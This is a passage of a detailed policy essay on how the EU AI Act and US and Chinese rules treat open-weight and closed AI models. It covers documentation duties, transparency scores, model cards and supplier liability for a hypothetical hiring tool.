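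The two small models are equally easy to download, inspect and misuse. The provider of the restricted one could avoid three duties by letting large companies use it for free, without changing anyone's safety. The licence test concerns who may use and share a model, which has little to do with how dangerous the model is.

The provider of the large model has some duties that are poorly suited to open weights. Guarding the weights against theft matters only until they are released, though the provider must still secure its own computers afterwards. It must also report serious incidents, but it may never hear of one that involves a downloaded copy.

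Size alone does not determine whether a model poses systemic risk under the EU's AI Act. Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the EU rules, puts frontier models with 70 billion or more weights in that category, but the Act sets no such cutoff. Training a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below the Act's compute threshold.

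### Objections to the exemption

Open Future's *A Frankenstein-like approach* (2023) criticised the exemption within days of the political deal on the Act. The group, which had worked with open-source developers on proposals for the law, wanted the same documentation duties for every model and further duties for the most advanced. It warned that open models could now be less well documented than closed ones. Well-run open-source projects write documentation anyway, so on this view the exemption saves them little work and mainly benefits careless developers.

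The case for lifting the documentation duties on open models is weaker than the case for lifting the duty to appoint a representative in the EU. People can examine an open model for themselves, but testing it does not show how its developer trained it or what went wrong along the way. Osborne says that many open-source developers already publish model cards, short documents describing a model, and that the Act encourages them to. But these cards are voluntary, so the authorities cannot insist on them. Hiring a representative could be a real burden for a small foreign developer, whereas writing down what it already knows about its model should not be.

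Open Future also feared that companies would adopt open licences just to avoid the duties, and inno3 warns of "open washing", in which a company calls a model open while its licence restricts what people can do with it. The guidelines deal with much of this by ruling out the usual restrictions. The exemption also saves only some paperwork, so a company with a valuable closed model is unlikely to release its weights permanently to get it. It is more likely to lead a company that already plans to publish its weights to choose a less restrictive licence. It gives the developers of the largest models no incentive, because they owe the full set of duties whether or not their models are open.

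Using computation to measure capability is a harder problem. The Commission itself calls computation "an imperfect proxy". One weakness is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a large model's answers, giving it some of the large model's abilities. Under the guidelines, the developer counts the computation that produced the answers, unless the answers are publicly available, but not the computation that trained the large model. (DLA Piper's summary reverses this, but the annex to the guidelines is explicit.) A distilled model can therefore be more capable than one would expect from its training figure.

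Someone who fine-tunes or otherwise modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes its provider only if the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the original was a systemic-risk model and its training computation is unknown, the threshold is a third of 10^25 floating-point operations. DLA Piper has seen organisations materially change an open-weight model's capabilities with far less computation. Someone who removed a model's safeguards and republished it would also fall well short of the threshold, because removing safeguards takes very little computation.

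In the Commission's defence, a provider can estimate computation before training starts, but can measure capabilities only once there is a model to test. Both thresholds also leave room for judgement, since the Commission can designate a model below 10^25 and its underlying test for fine-tuning is whether the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk changes significantly. A much lower threshold for fine-tuning would turn thousands of harmless fine-tuners into model providers. It would also do little about people who remove safeguards on purpose, since they are unlikely to file the required documents. The thresholds are a reasonable way to decide which companies the AI Office should look at, but a poor guide to which downloadable models are dangerous.

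### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year the Commission could not enforce these rules. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, and order a provider to reduce risks or take a model off the market. It can also fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the EU market before August 2025 into compliance.

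The EU presented its enforcement team two days before its enforcement powers took effect. The team has 38 staff, according to *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026). In a report cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the group Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with additional questions for providers of systemic-risk models. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, described the requests in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked some developers of the most advanced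 models how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing the weights, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright law. It wrote to developers that had not published the summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Open-source providers must also publish the summary, so some of them may be among the companies. Virkkunen did not name any recipients.

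In September, after the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a spokesman for the Commission said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall of an open-weight model such as GLM-5.3 would not reach the copies already on European computers.

By November the Commission was still gathering information. It had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the number of incidents, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Both companies are known mainly for closed models. It is not yet clear how the Commission will treat a large open-weight provider, particularly one in China. A provider whose model is open source and below the systemic-risk threshold does not need a representative in the EU.

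Uuk also describes an open letter in which civil-society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify providers' claims, including those about computation. The 10^25 threshold depends on such a claim, because each provider estimates its own figure, and the guidelines accept an error of up to 30%. A company that reports 9 × 10^24 operations could therefore have used 1.17 × 10^25 and still have made an acceptable estimate. Open weights make checking a little easier, because anyone can count the weights in a downloaded model, but checkers must still rely on the provider for the amount of training data.

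### China's rules

Many of the leading open-weight models come from China, which has no equivalent of the EU exemption. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and exclude organisations that develop or use models without offering such a service. A company that runs a downloaded model as a public chatbot has the same duties as one that runs a closed model, regardless of the model's licence or the amount of computation used to train it. These duties include a security assessment and a filing with the authorities if the service could influence public opinion. Publishing weights is not in itself a service of this kind, so the duties fall mostly on whoever offers the model to the public in mainland China.

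China could still restrict open models through export controls. A Huxiu commentary suggests that if Chinese developers signed up to EU codes to win European customers, Beijing might respond by limiting exports of frontier models' weights, though no such rule exists. Such limits would affect open-weight developers most, because publishing weights online exports them to every country at once.

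## Documentation duties for open and closed models

The AI Act exempts most open-source providers from two documentation duties because lawmakers considered a published model fairly transparent already. Whether they were right depends on how much of the documents' content people could work out from the weights.

### The EU's form, field by field

The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* lists what a provider should document. It is part of the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary code that independent experts drafted to help providers comply with the Act. Crosses beside each field show whether the AI Office, national authorities or downstream providers can have the answer. The table groups the main fields, and its last column compares them with what published weights show.

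| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers | Do published weights show it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name, versions, release dates, and any model it derives from | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Architecture, in about 20 words | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| Number of weights | To two significant figures | A range, such as 50 to 100 billion | The same range | Yes, exactly |
| Intended or forbidden uses, and suitable kinds of system | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
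| Hardware and software needed to use it | No | No | Yes | Partly |
| Types and sources of training data, and how the provider cleaned it | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| How the provider chose the data and screened it for illegal content and bias | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Steps of the training process, and reasons for the main choices | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Amount of training data | To two significant figures | To one significant figure | No | No |
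| Computation used for training | To two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No | No |
| Energy used for training | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The Code encourages providers to consider publishing some of their answers but does not require it. Downstream providers should receive the items intended for them without asking. The AI Office must request the items intended for it, state a legal basis and purpose, and ask only for what it strictly needs. National authorities must go through the AI Office. Everyone who receives the information must keep it confidential.

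The AI Office could use the figures on data and model size to check a provider's estimate of its training computation. A national authority investigating the supermarket's tool for ranking job applicants could find out how the model's provider looked for bias in the data. The software firm that built the tool would learn which uses the provider intended and what hardware the model needs, but it would have to ask about bias, even though it sells the hiring tool. Under the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), providers promise to supply further information that a downstream provider needs to understand the model's capabilities and limitations or to comply with the Act, normally within 14 days, though they can still protect trade secrets.

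The form has no field for test results or known failures. A separate chapter of the Code covers testing records, but only for systemic-risk models. For any other model, a downstream provider that wants to know what went wrong in testing has to ask for that information itself.

The recommended lengths of the form's written answers add up to about 3,000 words, though collecting the facts may take much longer than writing the answers. Providers must update the form when the model changes and keep old versions for ten years after release. Old versions are especially useful for open-weight models, because people may still be running weights that the developer replaced long ago.

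The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, IBM and Mistral. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai are not on the list. Companies that have not signed have the same legal duties but must show another way that they comply.

### Public reports in California and New York

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act take a different approach. They require developers to publish documents for anyone to read, and the documents are mainly about catastrophic risk. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the two laws with a draft federal bill that largely follows them. There are two main documents:

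- A frontier AI framework describes how a company handles catastrophic risk in general. It covers the level of risk at which the company would act, what it would do, how it protects its weights from theft, and how it decides whether to use or release a model. The company reviews the framework every year and publishes important changes within 30 days.
- A transparency report covers one model and appears by the time the developer releases it. It gives the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions, and information about risk assessments, the involvement of outsiders and steps to reduce risk.

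Neither law has separate rules for open and closed models. Both apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and only large developers have to publish a framework. In California, a large developer is one with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The compute threshold excludes most open models. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) say in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* that the few models known or projected to exceed it are closed. The invented model with 400 billion weights in the previous section took 3.6 × 10^25 operations to train. Its provider would need full documentation under EU law but neither of these documents under California law. More open models could cross the threshold as their developers train larger ones.

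Some of the required content is also less useful for an open model, such as the section on protecting weights from theft and any rules that the company tightens after a release. The most useful part of an open-weight developer's framework is therefore the part that explains how the developer decides whether to publish the weights.

California's transparency reports describe how the developer assessed the risk of a catastrophe but include little about how it trained the model, though another California law, AB 2013, requires developers to publish information about training data. The EU form gives officials a detailed account of the training, but the public does not see it. The federal draft would leave the state reports public, but it would also bar states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate model development, which could include SB 53 and RAISE.

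### What developers disclose in practice

Researchers at Stanford and other universities compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures how much companies publish about their models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, with one point for each "yes". Of the indicators, 34 cover how a company built its model, 30 cover the model itself and its release, and 36 cover how people use it and what the company does about problems.

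Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public documents with help from an AI agent. Two team members scored every indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could then correct errors or disclose more, which raised their scores by nearly ten points on average. A high score therefore partly reflects a company's willingness to spend time on the process.

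The average score in 2025 was 41 out of 100, compared with 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. IBM scored highest with 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored lowest with 14 each. The drop from 2024 is hard to interpret because the team made the test harder. Only nine indicators stayed the same, and 55 were new. Some companies did become more secretive, though. Meta, whose score fell by 29 points, published no technical report for Llama 4 (Stanford University, 2025). AI21 Labs disclosed its training computation in 2024 but not in 2025.

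In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), developers of open-weight models scored higher on average than developers of closed ones. The five with open-weight flagship models averaged about 50 points, and the eight with closed ones about 35. Much of the gap is due to IBM, without which the open-weight average falls to about 39. DeepSeek ranked third of the five open-weight developers with 32 points, lower than five of the eight closed developers. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta were all in the bottom half of the index.

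The results by subject are more informative than the totals. The table shows the share of available points that six well-known companies earned.

| Subject | Alibaba (open) | DeepSeek (open) | Meta (open) | Anthropic (closed) | Google (closed) | OpenAI (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic facts about the model | 75% | 75% | 75% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Size and content of training data | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
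| How the company acquired the data | 17% | 17% | 33% | 25% | 33% | 8% |
| Risks | 0% | 20% | 20% | 60% | 20% | 60% |
| Safeguards | 0% | 20% | 0% | 80% | 40% | 80% |
| Monitoring after release | 0% | 0% | 29% | 57% | 43% | 71% |

The three open-weight developers did best on facts such as size and architecture, many of which people could find by examining the model files. They disclosed only slightly more than the closed developers about training data, and mostly less about risks and safeguards. Their low scores for monitoring are partly unavoidable, because they cannot monitor downloaded copies. But that category also includes a policy for outsiders to report flaws and a promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith, both of which an open-weight developer could publish.

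Bommasani and colleagues make the general point in the California report that openness and transparency are related but "are not the same". They suggest that hosting sites and companies that run open models for others could report how widely people use them, since the developers often don't know. (Bommasani also worked on the Index and helped lead the group that wrote the EU's transparency chapter, so the three do not represent independent opinions.)

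The Index covers only companies' flagship models as of May 2025, which newer ones have since replaced. It leaves out universities and non-profits, some of which document their models unusually well. Moonshot is not among the 13 companies, and Z.ai, then better known as Zhipu AI, did not answer the researchers' invitation. The indicators also record only whether a company disclosed information, not whether that information is true.

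### Model cards and re-uploaded models

The main document for most open models is the model card on the page where people download the weights. Chae and colleagues argue that current cards are inadequate for people who build on these models, partly because the information does not accompany the weights.

Suppose a developer's card says that its model refuses 95% of harmful requests. A software firm fine-tunes the model on job applications, which may weaken the refusals, and uploads the result with the original card. Someone else compresses that version to run on laptops and uploads it with a two-line description that doesn't mention refusals. A company that traces the compressed model back to the software firm's page will find only the 95% figure, which describes the developer's original model. Both modifications would normally fall far below the EU's threshold for fine-tuning, so nobody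 would have to document them.

Chae and colleagues call this "documentation decay". They argue that it happens but do not measure how often. Their evidence is a survey of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026:

| What the researchers looked for | Models |
|---|---|
| A model card of any kind | 498 |
| Safety-specific fields | 376 |
| A stated licence | 425 |
| An acceptable use policy, which says what users may not do | 106 |

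Popular models in this group were no better documented than less popular ones. The amount of documentation depended mostly on the developer, with Meta and Google writing more about safety than Alibaba's Qwen team. Many cards contained only general warnings, such as that a model "may generate harmful content", and didn't describe what the developer had tested. Cards also often omitted whether another company's model had been used to produce the training data or judge answers during training. A firm then can't tell which other models' habits and biases its model may have picked up.

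The survey measured the depth of documentation by counting keywords, which is a crude method. The word "capabilities" is on the lists for both weapons risks and information security, so a card that mentions a model's "coding capabilities" would count towards both. The survey may therefore overstate how informative the cards are. To measure documentation decay, researchers would need to compare the cards of original models with those of their modified versions and check which statements had disappeared or become false.

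As a remedy, the paper offers a template for a "safety card". It asks the developer:

- which other models influenced this one, how, and what share of the training data came from them;
- whether people or AI models gave the feedback at each stage of safety training;
- how the model responded when testers made a harmful request directly, reworded it, presented it as fiction or built up to it over several messages;
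- how much data and effort it took to remove the safeguards;
- which failures the developer knows about, and what it did not test.

The template also includes a warning that its answers apply only to one release, and an instruction for anyone who modifies the model to retest it and update the card. The questions on known failures and on removing safeguards are the most valuable additions, since the EU form has neither. A developer might reasonably be vague in the field for the most effective way around the safeguards.

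The template may not work as intended. It is voluntary, it runs to several pages, and Chae and colleagues report no trial in which developers filled it in or downstream firms used it. Developers would still be describing their own products. People who make quick modifications, such as compressing a model over a weekend, are the least likely to repeat the safety tests. Hosting sites could help by automatically linking each modified model to the original card and marking which tests nobody has repeated. As future work, Chae and colleagues suggest something similar, with machine-readable records and digitally signed cards.

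They also want model cards, use policies and licences to agree with each other. Alibaba, for instance, has a usage policy for Qwen, but its model cards do not mention it, and most Qwen models come with the Apache 2.0 licence, which grants broad usage rights. A user could plausibly say that they never saw the policy and that the licence allowed what they did. US courts have often refused to enforce terms that a website merely linked to.

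### Apertus 1.5

Apertus, a family of models from the Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the national supercomputing centre CSCS, shows how much a developer can document. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report*, describe two models, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. The team published:

- the weights, including versions saved at major stages of training;
- the code for preparing the data, training the models and testing them;
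- a list of every training dataset, with its exact version and licence, all openly available for download;
- the examples and preference data used in later training;
- a charter of the principles that guide the models' behaviour.

The report also has sections on limitations and on manual pre-release tests in areas such as weapons, hacking, disinformation and health advice. The team released Apertus 1.0 in September 2025 with documentation that followed the EU's template.

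Access to a model's training data and to versions saved during training allows checks that the final weights alone do not. A researcher who finds that Apertus gives worse answers about one nationality can search the training data for the cause and compare the saved versions to see at which stage the problem appeared. With an ordinary open-weight model, the researcher could measure the problem but would have to guess where it came from.

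The team did most of this without being legally required to. Training the larger model took about 7 × 10^24 operations by the approximation in the previous section, which is below the EU's systemic-risk threshold. The model is free to download under Apache 2.0, so it would probably qualify for the open-source exemption.

Users must agree to an acceptable use policy before they download the final models. This makes it harder for them to claim that they never saw the policy, and it gives the team a way to tell them about updates. Someone who gets a copy from another website would bypass both the agreement and the update notices.

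Apertus does not show that every developer could do the same without drawbacks. Public institutions built it on a public supercomputer, using only openly available data and honouring website owners' requests to opt out. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that fully open models are still less capable than open-weight ones. A company that licenses newspaper archives can't publish them, and one facing copyright lawsuits has reasons not to disclose its sources. But a company can describe data that it can't share. IBM, a commercial developer, earned all the Index's points for explaining how it built its model.

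### How far inspection can replace documents

The best argument for lighter documentation of open models is that tests are better evidence than a developer's word. If a developer claims in a model card that its model refuses to help with hacking, anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can test that claim and check what happens after fine-tuning. Customers of a closed model need documentation more because they can test only its answers and may not know when the developer changes it.

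This argument is sound for what researchers can learn from the weights, mainly the model's structure and behaviour, but not for training data. Researchers can sometimes prove that a passage was in the training data by getting the model to recite it, but a passage the model does not recite may still have been in the data.

Outsiders can't recover the developer's test records from the weights either. They can run their own tests, but none of the 13 companies in the Index adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, so it is hard to know which high scores to trust. Leaving out known failures wastes the most effort. If the developer knows that a model misreads foreign qualifications and doesn't disclose it, every firm that builds a hiring tool on the model has to discover the problem separately, and some will discover it only after rejecting suitable applicants.

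Judged this way, the EU exemption removes some duties it should keep. It mainly frees open-source providers from recording for the authorities how they trained the model, how they chose the data and checked it for bias, and how much computation they used. These are largely the items marked "No" in the last column of the first table. Open-source providers must still publish a summary of training content, but this makes up for only part of the missing information.

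A better rule would let open-model providers skip anything people can read from the released files, but still require answers about data and training. It would also require a short statement of tests and known failures for both open and closed models, since the EU form omits these. Small developers could object to the extra work, but most of the smallest models fall below the 10^23 threshold and are exempt. For the rest, the remaining answers would come to perhaps 2,000 words. Providers could give sensitive answers to the AI Office in confidence, as closed developers do, which should reduce the worry about lawsuits. The statement of known failures would need to be public, because open-model providers do not know who has downloaded their models and so cannot send the statement to those users.

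## Who answers when a model is built into a high-risk system

Under the AI Act, a software firm that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model is the provider of a high-risk system, whether the model is open or closed. The firm is responsible for the whole tool, including the parts it did not make. The choice of model affects how the firm gets the information it needs and whether anyone is required to help it.

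Suppose the firm builds two versions of the supermarket's tool. The closed version sends each job application, with scoring instructions, through an API to a model such as GPT-6 Astra. For the open version, the firm downloads a model with 7 billion weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, fine-tunes it on old job applications and runs it on its own servers.

Both versions are high-risk. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) put tools that score, rank or shortlist applicants in this category, and protect freelancers and platform workers as well as employees. Having a manager approve each shortlist would not help the firm, because a tool can be high-risk if it materially influences the decision, even if a person makes it (Angene, 2026, *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines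 on high-risk AI*).

### When the duties start

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the technical standards and many of the national authorities weren't ready. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which lawmakers adopted on 8 July and published on 24 July, set new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses that the Act lists in Annex III, such as hiring and credit;
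- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

Guides written before the change, including Osborne's, give the old dates. The suppliers' duties in Article 25 are in the same chapter, so their dates have moved too.

A hiring tool that is on the market before 2 December 2027 stays outside the rules until its design changes significantly. One lawful sale before that date also exempts later copies of the same type and model. Tools meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99* reports that Amnesty International criticised this clause, while the law was still a proposal, for letting companies deploy systems early without meeting the full requirements.

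The clause probably favours the open version. The firm can run the same downloaded weights for years, whereas a closed supplier may retire its model and force the firm to switch. The law does not specify whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change of design, but the firm would struggle to call the change minor if the new model ranked applicants differently.

### What the firm must do, and who has the information

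| Duty | Closed version | Open version |
|---|---|---|
| **Risk management:** find and reduce risks to applicants throughout the tool's life | The firm knows how the supermarket will use the tool; the supplier knows which risks it tested for | The firm knows the use and can test the weights; the model's developer knows what its own tests found |
| **Data governance:** use relevant, representative data and look for bias | The supplier has the training data; the firm has only its test data | The firm has the fine-tuning data; the developer has the original training data |
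| **Technical documentation:** show the authorities that the tool complies | The firm describes the tool; the supplier has most facts about the model | The firm can describe the model's structure and the fine-tuning, but not the original training |
| **Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity:** perform well and consistently, and resist attacks | The firm can measure results; the supplier knows about updates and weaknesses in its service | The firm can measure results and controls updates; it has to find weaknesses itself or learn of them from others |
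| **Logs:** record events automatically | The firm can record requests and answers; the supplier has any logs from inside its service | The firm can record everything |
| **Human oversight:** let people understand, question and overrule the tool | The firm designs this and the supermarket carries it out | The same |
| **Conformity assessment:** check all of this before sale | The firm, relying partly on the supplier | The firm, relying on its own tests and public documents |

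Oversight depends least on the model. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, attributes this to who has control, since the developer can't make sure that a recruiter checks the model's rankings. The supermarket, which uses the tool, can. It must train its staff, follow the firm's instructions, monitor the tool, keep its logs for at least six months and stop using it if it poses a risk.

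The firm can also do much of the accuracy work alone, because it can test the finished tool. It might submit 1,000 applications twice, once with men's names and once with women's, and compare the shortlists. The technical documentation has to give the tool's accuracy for the groups of people it will assess, so one overall score is not enough. Schnurr (2026) points out in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* that a supplier's own test results would still help the firm find the cause of a problem.

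Data governance is harder. If the supermarket has mostly promoted men, fine-tuning on its old applications can teach the model to prefer men. The firm has this data and can look for the pattern. It cannot check the original model's training data in the same way, whether the model is open-weight or closed. Schnurr suggests that suppliers should describe that data, their quality checks and the results of any bias tests.

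To look for ethnic or religious bias, the firm may need sensitive personal data. The 2026 law allows its use under strict conditions, including that no other party receives or has access to the data. The open version can meet this condition because everything stays on the firm's servers. In the closed version, the firm could keep a list of applicants' ethnicities to itself and send only the applications to the supplier. But an application may mention a church or a trade union, and sending it might break the condition.

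The firm carries out the conformity assessment itself. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems currently involve outside assessors, so Osborne's description of third-party assessment as a general duty does not fit hiring tools. The firm then registers the tool in an EU database and adds the CE mark to declare that the tool complies. If a supplier has left out something important, nobody independent is likely to notice before the supermarket starts rejecting applicants.

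### Why the open-source exemption ends here

The firm would still have these duties if it published the whole tool under an open licence. The Act's exemption for open-source systems does not cover high-risk systems, banned systems or systems subject to transparency duties, such as chatbots, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The exemption therefore applies mostly to software like spam filters, on which the Act imposes no duties anyway.

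This limit makes sense because publishing a hiring tool does not test it for discrimination or put a trained person in charge of it. Making the code public does not help a rejected applicant. The firm offering the tool also chose hiring as its use, so it can foresee the harm in a way that the developer of a general-purpose model can't.

The rules cover free products only if someone supplies them in the course of a commercial activity, so they don't apply to a person who uploads a free ranking program as a hobby.

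### What Article 25 requires of suppliers

Article 25 of the Act requires the firm and anyone who supplies part of a high-risk tool to make a written agreement specifying the information, technical access and other help the firm needs to comply. The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 25* lists AI models among the things a supplier might provide. The older text, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 25* reproduces, did not list them, so the change removes a doubt about whether model developers have this duty. The 2026 law also lets authorities fine those who breach this duty.

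Article 25 exempts suppliers of free and open-source tools and components, but not suppliers of general-purpose models. Read literally, it requires the developer of the open model to make a written agreement with the firm. Yet Article 53 exempts the same developer from preparing information for downstream providers. The two rules do not formally conflict, because Article 25 applies only if the model is built into a high-risk system, but the developer will rarely know that this has happened.

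The Apache 2.0 licence is a poor substitute for the agreement. Chae and colleagues describe open-source licences as one-sided grants that take effect without the user's assent, and Apache 2.0 provides the work "as is", with no promise of information or help.

Schnurr would limit the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract with the firm about the high-risk system. Other suppliers would pass information along the chain of existing contracts. If the firm bought the closed model through a cloud company, it would ask the cloud company, which would ask the model's developer. This would protect suppliers that don't know where their product is used, such as a website that an AI agent consults while running.

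But under this reading the developer of the open model would owe the firm nothing, and lawmakers' refusal to exempt open general-purpose models would have almost no effect. Schnurr wrote the paper for the think tank CERRE, in a series that received support or comments from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. Large suppliers would benefit from the narrow reading, although it addresses a real practical problem.

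It would be better for developers of open models to publish one standard agreement alongside the weights. It could list known failures and what the developer had tested, give an address for questions, and describe how the developer will announce flaws. The firm could accept it when downloading the model, much as people accept a use policy before downloading Apertus. Article 25 lets the AI Office write voluntary model terms for suppliers, and these could include a version for open models. According to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), in June the Office was preparing guidelines on suppliers' responsibilities.

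Schnurr, however, reads the article as covering only information that the firm needs for a specific legal duty, and suggests that a firm may ask for more about a component with more influence on the tool's risks. In a ranking tool, the model largely determines the ranking, so the firm would have a strong case for asking about bias but a weak one for asking to see the supplier's source code.

Another part of Article 25 covers companies that turn an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one. Suppose the supermarket skips the software firm and uses a general AI office assistant to rank its applicants. The supermarket becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties in the table. The assistant's developer must give the supermarket technical documentation, tell it about known limitations and failures, and let it run tests. The developer is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody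 may turn its product into a high-risk system. Most developers could add this to their terms, and the supermarket would then have to meet its duties without the developer's help.

The article has no equivalent opt-out for companies that supply a model to a firm like the one in the example. The Future of Life Institute reports that the AI Standards Lab had supported extending the duties to developers of general-purpose models, provided the law included such an opt-out. Schnurr wants suppliers to be able to rule out high-risk use, unless their marketing or other conduct shows that they accepted it. An open-model developer would have to word such a ban carefully, because a licence that forbids too many uses may no longer count as open source.

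### When fine-tuning makes the firm a model provider

The firm is the provider of the hiring tool, and it has made a new version of the open model by fine-tuning it. Under the Commission's one-third rule, the firm would normally also become the provider of a general-purpose model only if the fine-tuning took more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

If the original developer trained the 7-billion-weight model on 4 trillion tokens, this took about 1.7 × 10^23 operations, so the threshold is about 5.6 × 10^22. Suppose the firm has 200,000 old applications of 1,000 tokens each and trains on all of them three times:

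*6 × 7 billion weights × 600 million tokens ≈ 2.5 × 10^19 operations*

The threshold is more than 2,000 times this amount, so the firm would need about 440 million applications to reach it. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*, the threshold for an ordinary model like this one would be a third of 10^23 if the firm did not know the original figure and could not estimate it. Even a firm that exceeded the threshold would mainly have to document its own changes. Teichmann notes that it can rely on the original documentation for the rest.

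So the firm is almost certainly not a model provider, but it is still the provider of the hiring tool. The computation rule has little bearing on who is responsible to a rejected applicant, since a small amount of fine-tuning can change who gets the job.

A different test applies if the supermarket later fine-tunes the finished tool on its own staff records. The supermarket becomes the provider if it makes a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the original firm did not foresee in its conformity assessment and that affects the tool's compliance or alters its purpose. This test has no computation threshold, so an afternoon of fine-tuning could be enough. The original firm would then no longer be the provider of that copy, though it would still have to help the supermarket. The firm could prevent this by planning for yearly retraining in its original assessment and testing how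 far retraining can safely go.

Teichmann suggests judging fine-tuning by how much it changes a model's behaviour or by whether it gives the model a high-risk use. This test would fit the hiring tool better than counting operations, although a firm can measure a change in behaviour only after making it.

### What goes wrong in practice

In the closed version, the supplier can change the model while the supermarket is using it. OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o shows how much a model's behaviour can change under the same name. Suppose the firm repeats its test with 1,000 applications every week, and the tool normally shortlists 30% of both the men and the women. One Monday it still shortlists 30% of the men but only 24% of the women. The firm knows something has changed, but it can't look inside the model for the cause or restore the old version. If it had tested only once, before sale,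 it might not have learned of the problem until someone sued.

The firm could reduce this risk by asking for a contract that guarantees a fixed version of the model, notice before any change and enough time to test the replacement. Schnurr recommends that suppliers report important changes without being asked, since a customer can't ask about an update it doesn't know exists. A small software firm may lack the bargaining power to get these terms from a large AI company.

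The supplier may also refuse to give details, since suppliers can regard performance figures as sensitive and information about security weaknesses could help attackers. Suppliers that signed the EU's Code of Practice have at least promised to share the answers on its documentation form that are meant for downstream providers. Schnurr proposes that a regulator or an independent body check more sensitive facts and tell the firm the result. The Act does not yet provide for suppliers to report to a regulator instead of to the firm. Using an independent body would be easier, because the firm and the supplier could agree to it in their contract.

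In the open version, the weights change only when the firm changes them. If a problem appears, the firm can examine the model, go back to an earlier copy or pay any specialist to help. But the developer may not answer the firm's emails, and it has no list of users to warn if it finds a flaw.

These differences matter most after something goes wrong. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so illegal discrimination by the tool can qualify. The firm must report the incident to the national authority, investigate it and correct the tool. With the open model, the firm can rerun the rejected applications on exactly the same model, though perhaps without the developer's help. With the closed model, the firm may have a contact at the supplier, but the version used for those applications may no longer exist.

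For a firm with skilled engineers, an open model is easier to control and investigate than a closed one. A firm without them may be better off with a closed supplier that has agreed in writing to answer questions. It could also pay a company such as Fireworks AI to host an open model. The firm would then have a contract with the host, and could move the same weights to another host if the first was unhelpful. But the host may know no more than the firm does about how the developer trained the model.

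Another part of the 2026 law could be a template for duties that suit both kinds of release. From 2 December 2026, it bans AI systems that foreseeably produce sexual images of real people without their consent and lack adequate safeguards. If people get round the safeguards, the provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable for the system, and the law's introduction lists open-source release as a factor to consider. Providers that control access through a website may have to track misuse and respond to reports. Guidelines on Article 25 could likewise require suppliers that host a model to give notice of changes, and suppliers that publish weights to provide a public list of known flaws.

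### Duties for hosting platforms

A hosting site like Hugging Face sits between the open model's developer and the firm, but at present it has few duties under the AI Act, because the company that uploads a model remains its provider. The Act's definition of a distributor covers companies that make AI systems available and does not mention models. A site that offered a finished hiring tool as part of its business might count as a distributor and have to check for the CE mark, but one that hosts only the weights would not.

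The Act also leaves the EU's general rules for online hosts in place. Under these rules, a host is not liable for illegal material it doesn't know about, as long as it acts quickly once it finds out, and governments can't require it to monitor everything its users upload.

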